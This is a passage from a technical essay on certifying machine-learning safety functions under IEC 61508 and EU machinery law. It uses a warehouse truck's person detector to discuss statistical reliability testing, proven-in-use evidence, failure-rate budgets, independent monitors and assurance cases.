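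Ladkin is therefore right about the picture, but his objection is weaker against the classes. An engineer can still ask which properties the controller needs and whether methods exist to achieve them. In some respects the controller is an easier case than the truck's frozen detector. Its requirement, that the aircraft follow the pilot's commands in a defined way, is simple to state. The rule for changing the weights fits on one line, and control engineers can sometimes prove that the error will stay within limits, given certain assumptions about the aircraft. Such a proof is about the learning rule and holds for every value the weights may take. The oscillation in roll shows how much depends on the assumptions, so class II would be defensible only for a narrow range of flight conditions and with a pilot who can switch the network off. ISO/IEC does not make this classification either.

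### Self-evolving behaviour in EU law

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, lists products whose conformity the manufacturer cannot assess alone. For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but the requirement covers only those systems. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, following a correction to the original date.

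A warehouse truck that continued to learn from its own near misses would clearly be on the list. A detector with frozen parameters is a less certain case, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The detector arguably qualifies because its behaviour evolved from data during training and no programmer wrote it. But its behaviour does not evolve after delivery, and "self" suggests a machine that changes without its manufacturer's involvement. Requiring change after delivery is closer to ordinary language, but it would exempt the detector that missed the worker in the white overall while covering a small controller that adjusts one well-understood number in service.

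A maker who plans to sell the truck in the EU would be wise to involve a notified body in either case. Doing so costs little compared with a recall, and the notified body will have to ask for the evidence that TS 22440 was supposed to specify.

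## What can support a safety claim when the faults are not all known?

Nobody can write a complete list of the detector's faults, so a notified body that examines the warehouse truck cannot ask for one. It can instead ask the maker for operating records long enough to show that dangerous misses are rare, a calculation that counts the detector's misses together with random hardware failures, or a simpler device that protects people when the detector is wrong. Each of these works only under certain conditions, and the maker may need more than one.

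### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a fleet of identical trucks fails dangerously at a constant rate λ. The probability that the fleet runs for t hours in total without such a failure is

e^(−λt)

The maker wants to claim that λ is below some limit. The test should therefore be long enough that a fleet exactly at the limit would probably fail during it. For 95% confidence, the chance of such a fleet getting through without a failure must be no more than 5%:

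e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of one failure in a million hours, t is 3 million hours, equivalent to 342 trucks running day and night for a year. For 99% confidence, the factor is ln 100, about 4.6, instead of 3.

If the equipment rarely calls on the function, the maker counts demands instead of hours, and the same factor applies. The hours and demands in the next table come from Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, for 95% confidence that the failure measure is within the limit for each SIL:

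| SIL | High demand: failure-free hours | Devices needed to reach this in a year | Low demand: failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 million | 342 | 300 |
| 3 | 30 million | About 3,420 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 300 million | About 34,200 | 30,000 |

These figures assume no dangerous failures. If the fleet has one, the maker needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million for the SIL 2 claim, and must leave the system unchanged. In practice, most makers would correct a detector that had missed somebody, which would make it a different system.

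### When the hours count

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, assessors often meet developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and get a SIL. This usually fails because the records do not meet the formula's conditions.

One condition is that each result depends only on the current input, not on earlier ones. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than SIL 3 requires. But an operating system's results depend on what has happened since it started, so everything it receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one long input. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so the client's failure-free hours are little evidence of how the system will handle the next one.

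A frozen detector that examines one image at a time meets this condition much better. But successive images of the same person are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. If the truck takes ten images a second and a person is in view for five seconds, the 50 images count as only one encounter.

The future inputs must also follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical and explain why similar ones are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which the normal function stops working, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. If that combination never occurs in the records but occasionally occurs at the new site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

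Engineers may also be wrong about which inputs matter. In another example, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

For the truck, the equivalent is a move from an ordinary warehouse to a cold store where the staff wear white hooded overalls. Three million hours at the old site are no evidence about people in white overalls if nobody there wore them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Trucks at a single site also operate under the same lighting, among people in the same clothing and through the same seasons, so 342 trucks there give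 less varied evidence than 342 spread over fifty sites.

Somebody must notice every failure, too. If a worker steps aside in time, the miss may never reach the records. When people report only a fraction q of the misses, a record without failures limits λq instead of λ, and the maker needs

t ≈ 3 / (λq)

With one miss in ten reported, the SIL 2 claim takes 30 million hours.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Retraining the detector changes nearly all of its 25 million weights, so strictly speaking the count of hours goes back to zero. A maker who retrained every month would need about 4,100 trucks to collect 3 million hours before the next version replaced the current one. The new version will usually be better than the old, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a system. The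 only way they see to become confident in a correction is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

### How far testing can go

For the most demanding systems, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. The target is not excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

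Repairing the software during the test does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later correction improves reliability less. Similarly, after the truck's developers add crouching people and white overalls to the training images, the remaining misses will probably involve rarer cases, which take longer to find.

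Butler and Finelli also consider testing faster than real time. This is feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly, but they expect little benefit for flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

If the truck meets ten people an hour, it will have 30 million encounters in 3 million hours, which gives 1.5 billion images at 50 per encounter. A computer that handles a thousand images a second could process them in about 17 days. It is harder to obtain 30 million independent recordings from the right kind of site and have somebody establish where the people are. Simulated images would be cheaper, but they can contain only the people and clothing that somebody thought to include.

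Even a perfect record supports only a limited forecast. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees t₀ hours without a failure, should put the probability of a further t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance of another 300,000 failure-free hours is 91%, but the chance of another 3 million is 50%. A more optimistic estimate requires other evidence, such as a proof or a strong record with similar products.

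Statistical evidence can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The truck could be such a case at the lower levels. Thirty or 300 failure-free demands are easy to collect on a site where people often cross the truck's path, and a modest fleet could accumulate 300,000 hours.

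### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows evidence from service as "proven in use". Route 2H is a comparable provision for hardware. For software, Annex D of Part 7 gives guidance on existing programs with a record of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They say it contains less than a basic statistics course, although the standard restricts the techniques to people competent in statistical analysis.

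The technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-1 (IEC, 2016) adds requirements for reusing existing software. Developers can use it to claim that software is proven in use for all or part of a safety function, but only at SIL 1 or SIL 2. This limit fits the table above, since few manufacturers could document 30 million comparable hours.

IEC is less cautious about tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing, in which engineers estimate reliability from randomly chosen inputs, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. Such testing is least likely to succeed at that level, and IEC concedes in Part 7 that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

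Morikawa and Matsubara include proven in use among their five design concepts for machine-learning components. They read the rules as requiring exactly the same program on the same type of processor, with at least a year of history. They roughly score it as one of the two cheapest concepts, but it does not allow retraining. A maker who retrains the component to improve it can therefore no longer rely on this evidence.

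IEC has revised Annex D for the third edition, and Genorma lists new wording, explanations and examples. Better explanations should mean that fewer developers just enter the numbers, but they can't reduce the hours of operation required, because those follow from the arithmetic.

### Giving the network part of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes that developers treat a model's wrong answers as random failures. The designer would allocate part of the numerical limit on random hardware failures to the model, leaving the rest for the hardware.

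Their example is a SIL 1 function in low demand, which may fail on no more than one demand in ten. They give the hardware 0.05 and the model 0.05. The model sorts objects into two classes by a single measured number, and its developers assume that the number follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each class. Because they have only samples, they do not know the true mean and spread. They use pessimistic limits for both, and each limit has a small probability γ of being wrong. The model's share must cover the errors themselves, α, and this uncertainty:

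α + 2γ = 0.05, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Applied to the truck, the number could be the detector's score, and the dangerous error is a person whose score falls below the threshold. Suppose the sample of people has a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and that pallets are known to have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. The threshold that keeps α at 0.025 depends on how many people the developers have measured:

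| People in the sample | Highest permissible threshold | Pallets that cause an unnecessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| So many that mean and spread are certain | 6.1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 8% |

With less data, the developers must set a lower threshold, so the truck stops for more pallets. This is a sensible penalty for having less data. The method also gives the assessor a calculation to check, which the process rules for software do not.

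Morikawa and Matsubara suggest something similar, borrowing a formula from an IEC specification for safety sensors. The probability P of a safe output must satisfy

P > 1 − L / D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour. At SIL 2, with ten people an hour in the truck's path, the detector may miss no more than one in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence takes 30 million encounters, which at this rate is again 3 million hours.

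The calculation depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it supposes that the developers know the true model. Suppose one encounter in twenty takes place in the cold store, the detector misses everyone there, and all 200 people in the sample came from the main hall. The cold store alone then uses up the whole 0.05, and the developers could not have learned this from the sample.

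Claims at higher levels depend even more on the assumption. For SIL 4 in low demand, the same division would give an α of 0.000025, or one person in 40,000. A sample of 200 people will almost certainly contain nobody that unusual, so the claim would depend on the bell curve being accurate in a range where the developers have no data.

### The same image gives the same miss

A more basic objection is that a frozen network fails the same way each time it gets the same input. If the worker in the white overall kneels in the same place in the same light tomorrow, the truck will fail to detect him again. Braband and Schäbe write of "random behavior of the software itself", but IEC 61508 would class this as a systematic failure, and it sets no numerical allowance for systematic failures.

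Ladkin and Littlewood's account of software failure answers part of the objection. For a program without memory, they define a function that is 1 if the output for an input is correct and 0 if it is not. This function is fixed, which in their view makes software failures systematic. But the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so the probability of failure on demand is the probability that the next input is one for which the function is 0. A miss rate for the truck is therefore meaningful, provided the maker says which site it refers to.

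But the detector's miss rate differs from a hardware failure rate because the misses can all fall on the same person. Suppose 100 people work in the warehouse, each crosses the truck's path once a month, and the detector misses 1% of encounters. If the misses were spread evenly, it would miss each person about once every eight years. If it misses only the one employee who wears white, it misses that employee every month. Both cases use the same share of the failure budget, but no employer should accept the second.

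Nor do the usual remedies for random failures, a second processor or a replacement part, prevent such a miss.

The proposal is still useful if the maker applies the limit to each recognisable group and each part of the site as well as to the average. This takes more data. For a limit of 0.05, the maker needs about 60 failure-free encounters per group. At SIL 3, where the model's half of the budget is 0.0005, the maker needs 6,000 per group. The maker must still think of the right groups. Braband and Schäbe leave the problem open and end by challenging other researchers to find assumptions that engineers could check in practice and that would support a safety argument even for a classifier of points on a plane.

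### A laser scanner takes over the safety claim

Braband and Schäbe also describe a way to avoid the whole calculation. A sufficiently simple conventional monitor, with the necessary SIL, checks the machine-learning model's decisions and blocks dangerous ones. Morikawa and Matsubara list the same arrangement as the first of their five concepts and consider it the most applicable in practice, although it needs additional hardware. The monitor is assigned the SIL that the model would have had, and the model no longer counts as safety-related.

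On the truck, the monitor could be a laser scanner that sweeps the floor area ahead and opens its output when any solid object comes within 3 metres. The output feeds two contactors, which cut the drive power and apply the brake. If the risk assessment calls for SIL 2, the maker could divide the permitted failure rate like this:

| Element | Task | Must support | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
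| Laser scanner | Detect any solid object within 3 metres | SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Speed monitor | Keep the truck at or below 2 metres per second | SIL 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Stop circuit with two contactors | Cut the drive power | SIL 2 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brake | Stop the truck within 2.3 metres | SIL 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Camera and network | Slow the truck early when a person is near | No SIL | Not counted |

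The four rates add up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁶. The 3-metre range is sufficient only if the truck never exceeds 2 metres per second, so the speed monitor that guarantees this is as important as the scanner, though a designer may easily forget it.

The camera stays outside the safety function only under two conditions. The maker must be able to reach the tolerable risk without it; otherwise the camera falls under usage level A1 of TR 5469. The camera must also be unable to interfere with the elements that support the safety claim. Morikawa and Matsubara require an analysis of failures that could affect both parts at once or spread from one to the other. Such failures could arise from a shared power supply, or from a data connection through which the camera's computer could change the area that the scanner monitors. In a sound design, the scanner and the camera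 can each stop the truck, and neither can override the other's stop command.

A certificate for such a truck should name the element, the safety function and the permitted conditions of use, because the certifier may have examined only the scanner and the stop circuit. If the network is part of the claim, the certificate should also identify the exact weights, for example by checksum.

### When only the network can tell a person from a pallet

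The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. This does not matter while the truck is travelling, because the truck should stop for both. But to pick up a pallet, the truck has to drive right up to it, so somebody must switch the scanner off or reduce its range during the pickup.

Suppose the truck collects 200 pallets a day and each approach takes 30 seconds. The scanner is then off for 100 minutes a day, or 7% of the time. If people step in front of the truck ten times an hour, whatever it is doing, about 0.7 of these encounters per hour depend on the camera alone. Even if the entire SIL 2 limit is allotted to the camera, it may miss no more than one person in 700,000. This is only 14 times the miss rate allowed without a scanner, which was one in ten million, and nobody has evidence that the camera achieves either rate.

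The maker can often change the task instead. During the approach, the speed monitor could hold the truck at 0.3 metres per second, and a pressure-sensitive bumper could stop it on contact. Both are conventional devices that can carry a SIL, so the safety claim again doesn't depend on the camera. The site owner could also fence off the places where trucks collect pallets. The slower approach takes more time and the fencing takes up floor space, and managers may be tempted to remove these measures once the camera appears to work well.

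Letting the network override the scanner when it classifies the object ahead as a pallet with high confidence would make the truck stop less often. It would also bring back all the difficulties of using the camera as the only protection, because whether the truck stops for a person would then depend on the network's classification.

Several networks might take the place of the scanner. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using three or more, with different designs, training data and development teams, or with different kinds of input. If each network misses one person in 100 and the misses are independent, all three miss the same person once in a million encounters. But Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with independently written programs, reliability improved much less than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult for all of the programs. Similarly, if one person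 in 1,000 is so hard to see that all three networks miss them, the combined miss rate is at least one in 1,000, however well the networks detect everyone else. The concept also received the worst score of the five for cost and difficulty. A scanner and a camera have less in common than three cameras do, but both could miss a person lying on the floor, who may be below the scanner's beam and in a position that is rare in the training images.

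### Arguing from mixed evidence

By now the truck's maker has a calculation for the scanner, test results for the bumper, a number of recorded encounters and some rules for the site. An assurance case combines such material. It is a document in which the maker states a claim about safety, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each, so that somebody else can check the reasoning. Adler and Klaes recommend this for AI in place of tables that assign measures to each SIL. Part of a case for the truck might look like this:

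| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| While travelling, the truck stops for any solid object | Failure-rate calculation, braking tests with a full load | People lying below the scanner's beam |
| While approaching a pallet, it moves slowly and stops on contact | Tests of the speed monitor, measurements of the contact force | A person caught between truck and pallet |
| The camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000 at this site | 3,000 randomly chosen encounters without a miss | Cold-store staff appear in only a few of them |
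| Nobody on the site wears white overalls | Site rules, a monthly count from the recordings | Visitors and contractors |

Adler and Klaes suggest a fixed order of argument for the machine-learning component. The maker first shows that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that other parts of the system limit the consequences of a wrong answer as far as is reasonably practicable. The maker argues about the model only after that, claiming that the developers have reduced its critical errors as far as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining error rate meets a target. The first two steps matter most for the truck, because they would lead the maker to the scanner before anyone started counting the people the model missed.

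They also propose attaching indicators to the claims and continuing to measure them after delivery. Unlike a SIL on a certificate, an indicator can show the maker that an assumption has failed, perhaps before anybody is hurt. For example, the maker would know this if the monthly count of white overalls rose from zero to five.

The weak point is the final judgement about whether to accept the case. Two auditors may disagree about the same case, and Adler and Klaes report that nobody has objective criteria for accepting one. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found no plausible justification for relying on any of them when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Auditors also need to know safety engineering and data science, and few people know both. A checklist can be quicker and cheaper for a small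 manufacturer.

Can such a case ever match a SIL? Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that engineers can rarely assert a claim about safety with certainty. The consequences are easy to see in numbers. Suppose an auditor is 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 5% stands for a camera that misses everybody, and the probability of a miss at the next encounter is

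0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

Almost all of that figure comes from the auditor's doubt. The worst case is far too pessimistic for a camera that has already detected 3,000 people, but no one knows how far an auditor may relax it. If the auditor keeps the worst case, supporting a figure of one in 1,000 would take more than 99.9% confidence in the argument, and hardly anyone could honestly claim that much confidence in a chain of judgements.

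Combining evidence of a good development method with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the improvement is not dramatic. They consider a method that has succeeded in all n projects that used it. An observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

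The comparison is a little unfair to assurance cases, because a SIL claim for conventional software also rests on a convention rather than a measured failure rate. Adler and Klaes point out that IEC never stated how effective the recommended techniques have to be, so nobody can say which set of techniques would be equally effective for machine learning. An auditor can see where the argument is weak more easily in an assurance case than in a completed table of techniques.

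An assessor could reasonably accept SIL 2 for the truck's scanner, its bumper and the circuits behind them, based on the usual calculations. The safety case could then include the camera without a SIL, giving its measured miss rate and the site and dates of the measurement.
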